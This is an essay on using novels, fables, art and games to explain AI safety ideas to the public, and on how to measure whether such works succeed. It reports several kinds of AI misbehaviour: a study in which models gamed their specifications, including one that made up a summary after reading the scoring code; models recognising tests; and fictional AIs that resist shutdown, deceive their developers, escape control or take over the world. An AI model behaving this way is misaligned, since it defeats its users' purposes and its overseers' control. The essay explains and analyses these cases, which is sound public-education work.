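# Using fiction and games to communicate AI safety ideas to the public

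## What the stories and games are meant to teach, and what would count as success

Since about 2010, people worried about advanced artificial intelligence have written novels, fables and scenarios, designed games and commissioned art to explain their concerns to a public that does not read technical papers. A scenario is a detailed narrative of a possible future, with dates, offered as a forecast or an illustration rather than as entertainment. Two of the best-known works are *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan fiction novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online from 2010 to 2015, and *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player runs a paperclip-making AI. Some of these works are meant to show how an AI system could go wrong, others to teach habits of clear reasoning, and quite a few to do both.

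### How an AI system could go wrong

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a misaligned system might provide false information, conceal undesirable actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing the wrong goal. Developers train AI systems rather than writing each behaviour by hand, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the leading companies still lack a clear method of training models to reliably do what their developers intend. Experts disagree about how much this matters. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities this would require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

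The easiest failure to put in a story is specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a stated objective while defeating its purpose. King Midas is the traditional example, and modern cases are less dramatic but better documented. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings in which a language model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, the model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter but could not reach its quota honestly. Reaching it by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's, counted as gaming. In another, one of the articles the model had to summarise was an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Every leading model in the study gamed its instructions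 at least some of the time in most of the settings. The companies have since replaced several of these models, but the study points to a general cause. In four pairs of openly available models, training that rewarded correct reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

Specification gaming starts with a badly stated objective. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a well-stated objective, because two different goals may produce identical behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards. Researchers call a badly stated objective *outer misalignment* and a wrongly learned goal *inner misalignment*. Folklore has many examples of outer misalignment but very few of inner misalignment.

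Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment made well known by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows the reasoning. Someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. More steel means more paperclips, more money buys more steel, and more computing power yields better plans for getting both. The AI makes no paperclips if its owners switch it off, so plans that prevent shutdown score better than plans that allow it. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning leads the AI to turn everything, including people, into paperclips. The argument does not require the AI to have malice or a desire to live. Capping the order at a thousand does not obviously help, since a system that maximises its certainty of having made a thousand can always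 use more resources to count them again.

The example is meant to be silly. It separates two things people are used to finding together, intelligence and good sense about what is worth doing (the technical name for this separation is the orthogonality thesis). It doesn't show that real systems would reason this way, which is an empirical question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists attempted self-preservation, under specific circumstances, among the behaviours researchers have seen in controlled experiments.

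Another fear is that an AI will behave well only while someone is watching. Holden Karnofsky made this fear central to his January 2023 blog essay, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. He imagines a run of alarming incidents, after which developers train their systems harder, the incidents stop, and everyone relaxes. But the training has only taught the systems to cause trouble where nobody will detect it. Karnofsky compares testing such systems to policing professional cycling when Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean. He also borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that is nearly a fable. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, based on an interview the child designs. Some applicants are honest, some merely want to please, and some are after the money, but all of them have reason to interview well.

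In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that the AI systems of the day did not really do things like this. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly identify test prompts as tests, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites standard evaluations that failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Recognising a test falls far short of hiding a plan, but it does make a good test result less reliable.

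### Habits of reasoning

Updating on evidence is the first of the decision-making ideas that these works teach alongside alignment. It means changing a belief by as much as the evidence warrants, which depends on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that one AI model in five is misaligned and that an aligned model always passes a certain safety test. If misaligned models pass one time in ten, the chance that a model which passed is misaligned is (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1), or about 2.4%. If misaligned models recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, the chance is about 18%, barely below the original 20%, even though the tester sees a pass in both cases. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which a character in a novel can apply without writing it down.

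Noticing one's own biases is a related skill. One such bias is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed claim as more probable than a vaguer claim that includes it. For example, a blackout in Ohio caused by a rogue AI can seem more likely than a blackout in Ohio. In his 2025 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, the novelist Max Harms lists this fallacy among the reasons stories persuade, since a detailed story feels real even to a reader who knows it is invented. This is awkward for a novelist who wants to help readers overcome the bias, because the novel also relies on it.

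In a coordination problem, each party does what makes sense on its own, and all of them end up worse off. The standard example here is a race between AI developers. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down and test more carefully, but a company that slows down alone falls behind and prevents little, so it and its rivals all keep going. Karnofsky distinguishes a "caution" frame, in which the danger is that a furious race leaves everybody worse off, from a "competition" frame, in which what matters is who gets there first. He has some sympathy with both, but fears that the competition frame spreads more easily because it is easier to understand.

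### Five different kinds of success

People who praise or dismiss a work of this sort often have different results in mind. At least five need keeping apart.

| Outcome | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People read, watch or play the work | Sales, downloads, numbers who finish |
| Comprehension | They can explain the idea and apply it to a case that the work did not contain | A test with fresh examples |
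| Changed belief | They think the problem more likely or more serious (or less) than before | The same questions before, just after and months later, with a comparison group |
| Entry into the field | Someone starts work or study in AI safety who would not otherwise have done so | Career histories, with some estimate of what would have happened anyway |
| Influence on policy | An official, a legislator or a company acts differently | Records or testimony that tie the decision to the work |

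*Terminator 2* reached a large audience, taking about $520 million at the box office. In its back story, the military network Skynet attacks humanity after its operators try to shut it down, which is close to a textbook case of instrumental convergence. Yet a viewer can remember the metal skeleton and the motorcycle chase without learning why a machine might resist being shut down. Many people in AI safety complain that such films did harm by making the real concern sound childish. Karnofsky partly agrees, noting that people balk at the subject's "sci-fi" feel, but he also points readers to the journalist Matt Yglesias, who defends the Terminator comparison.

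A message can also do harm by achieving one of these outcomes. Karnofsky describes someone trying to convince a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The power is easier to grasp, so the friend takes in only that half, decides that the right people had better build it first, and goes to help them. The friend has changed beliefs and even careers without understanding the message, and from Karnofsky's point of view the career change is in the wrong direction. He says he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, which he does not identify.

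Novelists in this field tend to claim the opposite pattern, a modest audience and a large effect on a few of its members. Harms reports that several people in AI safety credit his novel *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the risk and changing their lives. These are personal testimonies relayed by Harms himself, so they show that such readers exist but give little indication of how many there are. They do suggest that a writer has to choose, since a novel that is ideal for moving a few readers deeply may be useless for winning broad agreement. Tim Underwood, a self-published novelist who surveyed the research in *When can writing fiction change the world* (2020), thinks that democratic majorities need broad and shallow agreement, while a cause that needs a small number of people to change careers gains more from moving those few deeply.

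### The case for fiction, and the doubts

Karnofsky did not write his essay for novelists in particular, but it became a starting point for them. In March 2023 a writer using the name Bard published *AI Fables*, a forum post that boils the essay down to six messages worth spreading:

- People should worry about a conflict between misaligned AI and all humans.
- AI systems could behave deceptively, so apparent evidence of safety might mislead.
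- AI projects should demonstrate safety before they deploy powerful systems.
- Alignment research is a fine and useful thing to do.
- Companies and other institutions may have to act in unusual ways.
- The world is not ready.

Bard then sets this list aside because it consists of conclusions. Bard, who professes to dislike propaganda and to be unsure whether AI will cause a catastrophe, would rather give readers ideas they can use to reach their own conclusions. The replacement list contains smaller ideas: neural networks are black boxes, an AI is unlikely to think as a person does, a system could act aligned until it no longer has to, and an arms race can end where no participant wanted. Bard argues that fiction depends on details and so is suited to conveying them. Fiction can also give readers an intuition for a claim that an essay would only state. For example, it can convey that an AI's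 psychology may be alien by showing characters who run up against it.

Karnofsky's own standard fits this better than the six headlines suggest. He puts comprehension before belief: he wants people to understand the problem well enough to defend their position in a detailed argument, and sees little value in simple agreement.

Harms adds reasons to think that fiction has its own advantages. Readers argue less with a character than with an essayist. They also keep reading for longer. He has met many lay readers who finished *AI 2027*, a long scenario about the near future of AI, but would never have got through a technical paper half its length. A novelist can also stipulate what experts dispute, so the story can go ahead without settling whether some present-day model is really power-hungry or only playing a role.

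A more ambitious argument, also made on the forums, is that realistic depictions could spread concern well beyond the people who already share it. For that to happen, a story must first reach a large audience despite the constraint of realism, then leave a good part of that audience thinking the danger is serious, and their concern must then lead to research, money or better policy. Each step can fail separately. Incidents with real AI agents in 2026 have made some of these plots seem less far-fetched, so stories now need to explain the danger more than they need to convince people that it is possible.

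Bard recommends tales of genies and golems for teaching outer misalignment, but a commenter on the post objects that they teach something false. In a genie story, the wisher can at least make a wish, and the trouble lies in the wording. The commenter argues that with modern training methods, nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system a particular wish in the first place, so readers learn to think about the wrong problem. Another commenter thinks the lesson about careful wording still holds. The objection seems right about the hardest version of the problem but too strong as a general rule, since the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested did follow the letter of what somebody had written.

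Harms concedes that nearly all of fiction's advantages work equally well for conveying falsehoods. He once confidently told a stranger at a party that the Disney corporation did not own Disney World, a claim he had absorbed from a science fiction novel. Critics use the term "fictional evidence" for the broader mistake of treating events in a story as if they were observed cases.

A second worry is that the effects are small or reach the wrong people. Underwood, who wants fiction to work and makes his living from it, found the research discouraging in places. Readers who reject a book's view of the world mostly don't pick it up, and the few who do tend to call it unrealistic. Changes in attitude fade. Very bleak stories can leave people feeling too helpless to act. Even a reader whose new conviction lasts may have no way to act on it if there is no relevant organisation or vote.

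Direct argument may work better than fiction. Karnofsky advises communicators to favour sustained, repeated contact with people who know them over anything designed to go viral, and a conversation or a series of essays fits that advice more easily than a novel. A novel also has to be better written than an essay to convey its point, because few people finish a clumsy one. Harms came to the field by stumbling on Yudkowsky's technical work, and he sees no obvious tilt towards either HPMOR or the non-fiction in what others tell him about how they got involved.

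## How stories and images represent alignment problems

Yudkowsky wrote a great deal about how to think in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, but very little about AI. He posted the novel in instalments on a fan fiction site. It runs to 660,000 words over 122 chapters, according to its entry in Fanlore, a wiki maintained by fans. In this version, Harry's aunt has married a biochemistry professor, and Harry grows up in a loving home with a passion for science. When he learns that he is a wizard, he sets out to discover how magic works.

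Yudkowsky was open about wanting the novel to do more than entertain. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, which was called the Singularity Institute when the novel began. In his notes, he directed readers to the Sequences, his long series of blog essays on reasoning, and he released chapters sooner when donations to the institute reached a target. Some fans resented this. Fanlore quotes one who compared the book to Ayn Rand's novels, with characters as mouthpieces, and another who skimmed whenever a character began to lecture.

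Yudkowsky wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* as fiction because he thought an essay couldn't convey what reasoning feels like. In Horgan's interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he could explain a proof of Bayes' rule with diagrams, but to make someone feel what it is like to use the rule, he had to write a character using it. Rationalist fiction applies this idea by having characters solve problems through explicit reasoning that readers could follow and reuse. In his preface, Yudkowsky promised readers that they could solve the book's mysteries from the clues, but warned them that not everything Harry does is wise.

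### Three lessons in method

On the train to school, Harry gives Hermione Granger a puzzle. He has written down a rule that some triplets of numbers obey, including 2-4-6. She can propose other triplets, and he will tell her whether each one fits. She tries 4-6-8, 10-12-14, 1-3-5 and −3, −1, 1, gets a yes every time, and announces that the numbers go up by two. Harry hints that the test is harder than it looks. She tries 2-5-8 and 10-20-30, gets two more yeses, and settles on numbers that rise by equal steps. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Hermione never got a no because she proposed only triplets that fit her current guess.

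The chapter then gives Hermione a chance to use the lesson. Harry has made a spilled drink vanish from her robes, apparently by snapping his fingers. She had guessed that a charm on the robes kept them clean, and had tested this by pouring some of the drink on Harry's robes, where it also vanished. Now she looks for a case where the drink should stay if her guess is right. She pours some on the floor, it vanishes there too, and she realises that the charm was on the drink.

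Peter Wason published the number puzzle as a psychology experiment in 1960. Harry's claim that only 20% of adults get it right is close to the original result. South-Dickinson (2008) reports in *Logic Puzzles and Games* that 23 of Wason's 29 subjects got their first guess wrong. Yudkowsky had also explained the mistake in an essay, *Positive Bias*. In the novel, readers can make the mistake along with Hermione and then watch her apply the correction to something other than numbers.

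The puzzle exaggerates the lesson. Its true rule is broader than the obvious guess, so every triplet that fits the guess also fits the rule. If the rule had been narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, Hermione's habit of testing triplets that fit her guess would have worked, because the answer to 1-3-5 would have been "no" and shown her that the guess was wrong. Hermione can also unfold a piece of paper at the end to read the correct rule, while scientists have no such answer to check.

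A later chapter is about testing hypotheses. Harry suspects that the exact words of a spell don't matter, and that wizards think they do only because somebody once made them up and everyone since has believed in them. To find out, he gives Hermione prank spells she has never studied. Some come with the correct instructions, some with one word or gesture changed, and some with a false account of what the spell should do. Hermione doesn't know which are which, so her expectations can't produce the result. The narrator explains this precaution with the true story of Prosper-René Blondlot, a French physicist who announced the discovery of "N-rays" in the early 1900s. During a demonstration, an American scientist, Robert Wood, quietly removed a prism from the apparatus, and the expected results kept appearing.

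Harry's hypothesis fails within the hour. One spell produces a glowing green bat only if Hermione holds its three vowels in the ratio 3 to 1 to 2. When she uses 3 to 1 to 1, the bat doesn't glow. Harry asks whether more practice might help, but only because he dislikes the result, and asking breaks the procedure he wrote down beforehand. He had planned experiments until December, all based on a premise that the first test disproved. He concludes that he should run the quickest test that could prove an idea wrong before putting a lot of effort into it, while Hermione suggests the lesson is that her books were right and deserve more attention.

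Making the hero wrong was a good choice, because it teaches the reader to trust the method more than the person using it. But Yudkowsky decided what the bat would do, and few real experiments produce such a clear result in an hour with a single subject. The chapter can therefore show a reader how a blinded test works and why it makes sense, but it can't provide evidence that the advice works in practice.

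Near the end of the novel, Chapter 113 leaves Harry naked, holding his wand, facing Lord Voldemort and 36 of his followers. Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours to post a way for Harry to escape immediate death by his own efforts. If nobody found one, they would get a shorter and sadder ending. In the next chapter, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while using magic to loop an almost invisible thread around his captors' necks.

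The exercise is good training in planning against a cleverer opponent, since Harry can use only what earlier chapters have established and has to find something Voldemort overlooked. It also relies on Voldemort letting him keep the wand, a lapse that a superior opponent might not make. People who work on AI safety might also notice that anyone trying to confine a very capable AI would be in the position of Harry's captors. They control nearly everything around him, and he still beats them with one tool and some conversation.

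Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* represents AI mostly indirectly, through magic. The inscription on a magic mirror, read backwards, promises to show the viewer's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and he once proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Later, Voldemort fears a prophecy that Harry will destroy the world, so he makes Harry take a magically binding vow not to. Readers who already know the field will recognize the vow as an attempt to constrain a dangerous agent, but other readers won't connect it or the mirror to AI.

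Yudkowsky has since admitted that he badly misjudged what readers would notice. He told Gretta, in *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, that he had expected them to realise that one of Harry's teachers was Voldemort, as in J. K. Rowling's first book, but many never did. Some used a clue he had left unknowingly to build a careful case that the teacher was a time-travelling Harry. He said the main thing he learned as an author from writing the novel was that he was being far less clear than he thought. Readers who missed the villain's identity probably also missed much of the novel's material on AI.

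### Bostrom's sparrows

Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable about sparrows who want an owl, which illustrates his lesson about AI. The book is about the control problem, which is how people could keep a system much more capable than themselves from acting against their interests. The fable is about a page long, short enough to compare with the book's argument piece by piece.

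| In the fable | In the argument about AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine an owl that could help them build, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. | People want powerful AI for sensible reasons. | No sparrow stands to get rich from owls, and no rival flock is looking for one. |
| Pastus, an elder, proposes to send scouts for an owlet or an egg. A crow chick or a baby weasel might also do. | Developers will take whatever kind of system turns out to be capable. | An owl's nature is fixed before the scouts find it. Developers train their systems, so they influence what they get. |
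| Scronkfinkle, a fretful sparrow with one eye, asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. | Safety research should come before the powerful system. | Taming means restraining appetites that an animal already has. Alignment aims at a system that has the right goals to begin with. |
| Pastus answers that taming sounds very hard and finding an egg is hard enough, so they should start with the egg. | Companies build the capability first and plan to solve safety later. | This part fits well, though real companies do some of both at once. |
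| The flock flies off. Two or three sparrows stay behind and find that taming is indeed very hard, especially without an owl to practise on. | A few researchers work on theory with no advanced system to study. | This described 2014 better than it describes 2026, when researchers run experiments on capable models every day. |
| Those who stayed worry that the flock will return before they have an answer. Bostrom leaves the ending open. | Nobody knows how much time there is. | The sparrows wait for a single egg. AI has arrived as a long series of systems, each of which people can study before the next. |

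The fable makes a concise point about the order in which to do things. It is also fairer to Pastus than it first appears. He is right that taming an owl would be difficult, and his plan would give the sparrows an owl to work with. Bostrom shows that those who stay behind make slow progress because they lack one. Someone who thinks early safety research was bound to be guesswork could quote the fable in support. Bostrom still sides with Scronkfinkle, dedicating the book to him and his followers.

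The fable doesn't explain why the owl would be dangerous, since everyone knows that owls eat small birds. Bostrom's argument about AI rests instead on instrumental convergence, which applies even to an AI with a harmless-sounding goal. A reader who knows only the fable may conclude that the worry is about a predatory machine like the Terminator. The rest of the book explains why AI could be dangerous without being predatory, but people are more likely to hear the fable than to read the book.

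### Stories in which the AI wins

In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the fan fiction writer Iceman, a games executive wins the contract for the official My Little Pony online game and builds an AI, Princess Celestia, to run it. According to Fanlore, her one drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. Celestia needs people's consent to copy their minds into the game, so she persuades each person with arguments tailored to them. Eventually she takes the Earth apart to make more computers.

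Celestia games her specification, but the people in her care are happy, which makes the story more unsettling than one about a paperclip factory. Her designer got nearly everything right. The designer accounted for consent and for differences in people's values, but also included ponies in the goal, so everyone who remains is a pony for ever. Some readers would choose that life. The story has the same weakness as genie tales, because it assumes that Celestia adopts exactly the goal her designer wrote down.

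In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, nobody gives the AI a goal of conquest. A researcher at a large technology company runs an automated search for better ways to train models, and one of the resulting systems is much more capable than anybody expected. It has read a great deal of internet text, including discussions of paperclip maximisers. It considers the possibility that it is one, works out what such a system would do, and starts doing it. Gwern linked many of the steps to real research papers so that readers can check them.

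The links between events in a story make each step more credible without making the whole sequence likely, so they can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy. If a story needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 11%, even though no single step looks doubtful.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in September 2025, contains a story open to the same objection. A fictional company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable does much of its thinking in a form its makers can't read, and concludes that it would do better without their control. It copies itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease that leaves humanity dependent on AI for treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares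 say that events won't happen this way. They compare the situation to chess against a far stronger program, where a beginner can't predict the moves but can predict who will win.

This is a reasonable answer to the arithmetic, since many different routes could lead to the same result. It also means that the story can't support the conclusion. If Sable's moves are only an illustration, the reasons for believing that some such set of moves exists have to come from the argumentative chapters on either side. A reader who found the story frightening but those chapters unconvincing would not have a good reason to accept the conclusion.

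*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is easier to prove wrong because it gives dates. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that take over more and more of its research, each speeding up development of the next. A Chinese competitor steals one of the agents, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. Training rewards the agents for appearing honest and producing results, and the fourth, Agent-4, develops its own goals and secretly tries to make its successor pursue them. The company's researchers find evidence of this, and a small committee must decide whether to continue.

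*AI 2027* has two endings. If the committee carries on, AI systems gain the trust of both governments and kill almost everybody in 2030. If it slows down, the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read and builds safer systems from them. Humanity survives, but a very small group of people ends up controlling the future.

*AI 2027* is unusual in building its plot around inner misalignment, a failure with few examples in folklore. It follows a series of AI agents through training, so readers can see the systems' goals diverge from what the company rewards. The scenario is weaker at portraying outside influences. One company, two governments and a handful of officials make nearly all the important decisions, while courts, voters, other countries and ordinary delays have little effect on them. This makes the story easier to follow, but it also makes the race harder to escape.

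Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016) is narrated by one of several minds that share a robot body. Each mind has a single purpose, and the narrator's is to gain human esteem. Its warmth towards people is therefore sincere in one sense and purely strategic in another. Readers can see both at once, which nobody outside the robot can do. However, the narrator has to speak in clear English. A real AI system may have no such inner voice, and the novel could easily lead readers to expect one.

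In *Red Heart* (2025), Harms turned from a failure of alignment to a proposed remedy. A secret Chinese project has built an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from the people in charge of it and does not resist being changed or switched off. Much of the danger then comes from the AI's owners instead of the AI, since it will accept correction from whoever is in a position to give it. Harms can also dramatise how an AI that really welcomes correction and one that is waiting for a chance to resist could behave the same way for most of a book, which is hard to convey in the abstract. The novel can't show that anyone knows how to build a corrigible AI.

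### A monster and a museum

The best-known picture in the field is a drawing of a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. A Twitter user called Tetraspace drew it in December 2022, with the same creature beside it holding up a small smiley-face mask. The body represents a model that has learned to predict enormous quantities of internet text, and the mask represents further training in which developers reward the answers that people like. In Lovecraft's story, an older race bred the shoggoths as labourers and later lost control of them, so for people who have read it, the monster also suggests losing control of AI.

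The drawing of a tentacled creature in a mask quickly and effectively shows that training a model to be polite doesn't reveal what is going on inside it. But it gets at least two other things wrong. A mask leaves the face under it unchanged, whereas this training alters the same network that learned to predict text, so there may be no untouched creature underneath. The tentacles also depict the inside of the model as horrifying. The argument leaves open what the inside is like, and that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution.

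The Misalignment Museum opened in San Francisco in March 2023 as a temporary exhibition. Its premise is that an AI killed most of humanity, regretted it, and set up the museum as an apology to the survivors. One sculpture, which illustrates the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, shows two people embracing, both made of thousands of paperclips. Visitors can see from it, more quickly than from a written explanation, that the AI in the thought experiment uses people as material and has no grudge against them.

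The apology is funny, but it contradicts the thought experiment behind the sculpture. An AI that comes to regret what it did has come to care about people on its own. Visitors who took the premise seriously would have some reason to expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine will eventually become kind.

### Stories in which alignment succeeds

Nearly all of these works are about failure, and some people in the field think this is a mistake. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. She argues that people can't steer towards a good future they have never imagined. The institute has therefore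 run a competition for teams to design worlds with friendly AI and supported a contest for television scripts.

Netcentrica, a retired writer, made a similar case in *The Alignment Problem Needs More Positive Fiction*, a letter drafted to an AI research centre at Berkeley but posted on a forum instead. The letter points out that safety researchers give plenty of evidence of danger but rarely describe what success would look like. It also argues that writing a story about alignment tests the writer's understanding, because the writer has to turn a vague idea into a specific machine acting among specific people. This reason applies to any story about alignment, hopeful or not.

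Netcentrica's own stories show how hard this is. Netcentrica has written dozens about kind, perceptive robots called Companions, and says they have almost no conflict and little drama. When a reader objected that stories with a serious treatment of alignment could still be popular, Netcentrica agreed that a story could have action and romance and still show alignment going right. A bigger problem is the stories' premise that intelligence becomes more cooperative as it becomes more advanced. If that were true, nobody would need to solve the alignment problem, so the stories depict a world where the problem never existed.

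According to Scientific American, the script that won the first contest is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally, until the first murder in a generation upsets everyone. The plot comes from the murder, while the good AI is part of the setting. Yudkowsky told Gretta that he kept Harry interesting by strengthening the people around him instead of giving him extra weaknesses. A writer who uses this technique in a story about AI will tend to make the AI an increasingly strong adversary.

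A failure has a cause, a moment and a victim that a story can show, while a success may consist of a disaster that doesn't happen. Nobody has a solution to alignment that experts accept, so a writer who wants to show one must invent it or leave it vague. *AI 2027* bases its better ending on a real research idea, keeping a model's reasoning readable, but assumes that the idea works.

The green bat episode suggests a way around some of these problems. Harry is confident, runs a simple test, and finds out that he is wrong, with no harm beyond a lost hour and some embarrassment. A story about AI could follow the same plan, with researchers who discover in time that their system isn't what they thought it was. It would have conflict and show good practice without pretending that anybody has the final answer.

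## How games turn alignment problems into rules

Ian Bogost, who studies and designs games, coined the term procedural rhetoric for persuasion through rules instead of words or pictures. A game designer decides what will happen in response to each of the player's choices, instead of deciding on one course of events as a novelist does. Players find out what happens by trying things, so they learn a claim by acting in a small world whose rules make it true.

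Bogost introduces the idea in *Procedural Rhetoric*, a chapter of his book *Persuasive Games*, using *Tenure*, a computer simulation that Owen Gaede wrote in 1975 for new schoolteachers. The player has to get through a first year of teaching and have their contract renewed. When Bogost played, one of his best students kept arriving late. He chose to talk to the boy, which pleased the principal, and learned that the maths teacher was keeping the class past the bell. Confronting the maths teacher risked gossip in the staff room. Complaining to the principal might look indecisive, and leaving the boy to sort it out might make him think less of Bogost. Bogost took the game to be an argument that school politics affects everything a teacher does. The player learns this by repeatedly dealing with those politics, so no character has to state it.

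The technique is older than computers. Elizabeth Magie used it to criticize landlords in *The Landlord's Game*, the forerunner of Monopoly. But players learn only what follows from the rules. Gaede chose how the principal would react, just as Yudkowsky chose what the green bat would do, so players have to judge for themselves whether a real school works that way.

Players can also miss the point, as Bogost found with his own *Cow Clicker* (2010). He made it to parody Facebook games, and it let players click a picture of a cow once every six hours. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) reports that it drew more than 50,000 players within a few months, many of whom simply enjoyed it.

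### Universal Paperclips

*Cow Clicker* was one of the inspirations for Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* (2017), an incremental game, in which the player grows a number, automates the growth and then manages the automation. The number is a count of paperclips, which starts at zero and goes up by one each time the player clicks a button. The player sells the paperclips to buy more wire and adjusts the price to suit demand. Before long the player can afford an AutoClipper, which makes paperclips without clicking.

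The first screen of Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* gives almost no sign that the player is an AI. Schmalzer contrasts it with *Lemonade Stand* (1979), a similar-looking business game that opens with a cheerful welcome to a small town in California. Lantz's game opens with a single curt line of welcome after a symbol that resembles a command prompt. By the time players realise they are playing an AI, they have been pursuing its goal for a while. An essay on the paperclip maximiser can't easily create this experience, because its readers don't start out wanting paperclips.

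At 2,000 paperclips the player gains a resource called trust, which represents how much computing power humans will allow the AI. The Universal Paperclips Wiki explains that each unit buys either a processor, which generates "operations" faster, or memory, which lets the player store more of them. Operations pay for research projects. More trust arrives as production passes 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000 paperclips, but the player can also earn it by doing people favours. The Universal Paperclips Wiki lists the prices. ("Yomi" is a currency that the player earns by running tournaments between strategies.)

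| Favour | Price | Trust gained |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for male baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |
| A cure for cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |
| World peace | 30,000 operations and 15,000 yomi | 12 |
| A solution to global warming | 50,000 operations and 4,500 yomi | 15 |
| A first cash gift to the supervisors | $500,000 | 1 |
| Each further gift | $1 million, doubling every time | 1 |

Universal Paperclips demonstrates instrumental convergence well, since a player who wants only paperclips spends the first part of the game collecting money, computing power and human goodwill. The player can earn trust by curing diseases, and has no other use for the cures. Curing baldness takes less computing power than curing cancer and earns twice as much trust. Even bribery makes sense, although the ten gifts cost $511.5 million in total.

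The dangerous choice comes at the end of this stage. For 70,000 operations the player can develop HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". They do nothing until the player spends 100 trust on a second project, "Release the HypnoDrones", described only as "A new era of trust". The player has been saving up for this project and buys it without any character giving the order. The AI then takes over the world, and trust stops mattering because the player no longer needs anyone's permission. AI safety researchers call such a move a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough.

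The player has little choice, however, because refusing to release the drones doesn't lead to another stage, such as running an honest paperclip company. A player who has bought all the cures can still close the browser at this point, leaving behind a world with no cancer or war. That is probably the best ending for humanity, but it doesn't feel like winning because the paperclip count is the only score.

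In the second stage, drones collect matter and turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into paperclips. The screen shows about six octillion grams of "available matter", roughly the mass of the Earth, including its people. When the matter runs out, the player dismantles the factories and launches probes that copy themselves and spread through space. The player has escaped human control but now has an alignment problem too, because some of the probes abandon the goal of making paperclips. The game calls this value drift, and once a million probes have drifted, they start a war.

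The game can end only when all the matter in the universe has become paperclips, about 3 × 10<sup>55</sup> of them. The defeated drifters then offer the player exile in a new universe, where the game starts again. If the player declines, they dismantle the remaining probes and factories, and finally the AI's own processors and memory, to make the last few paperclips. The ending shows that the AI protected itself throughout the game only because doing so helped it make paperclips, and it gives itself up as soon as that yields more of them.

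The idea that *Universal Paperclips* teaches best is that a capable agent can pursue a fixed and pointless goal without limit. *2017*, from 50 Years of Text Games, reproduces an interview in which Lantz said that players are intelligent, yet for hours they want only more paperclips. They experience the orthogonality thesis firsthand. Yudkowsky praised the game for helping people understand what it is like to be something very far from human.

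Other players took away something else. In Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, the critic described feeling less like the AI than like an amateur researcher lending it processing power. A writer for VICE found the game a moving meditation on desire, and some reviewers saw it as a satire of capitalism. These are all reasonable responses to the same rules, and a player could have any of them without learning much about AI risk. Experiments are needed to find out how many players do learn something about it.

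The game doesn't explain why a trained system would come to have such a goal. In Bostrom's version of the thought experiment, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the AI's goals. Lantz omits even that explanation and sets the goal from the first click. Players adopt it because that is how people play games. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* states the thesis as a claim that at least one such agent is possible, not as a claim about every way of building an AI. Someone who doubts that modern training would ever produce a paperclip maximiser will find no reason to reconsider in the game.

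### Games about running an AI company

Other designers put the player in charge of building the AI, so the game can at least address where the AI's goals come from. Shahar Avin and other researchers at the University of Cambridge modified *Civilization V*, a strategy game in which players lead a civilization through history. According to MIT Technology Review, players can invest in AI research and succeed by creating a smarter-than-human AI, but the risk of a rogue AI grows in the meantime, and only safety research reduces it. Avin wanted to test his group's understanding of the problem by turning it into rules, see what players would do, and reach a wider audience.

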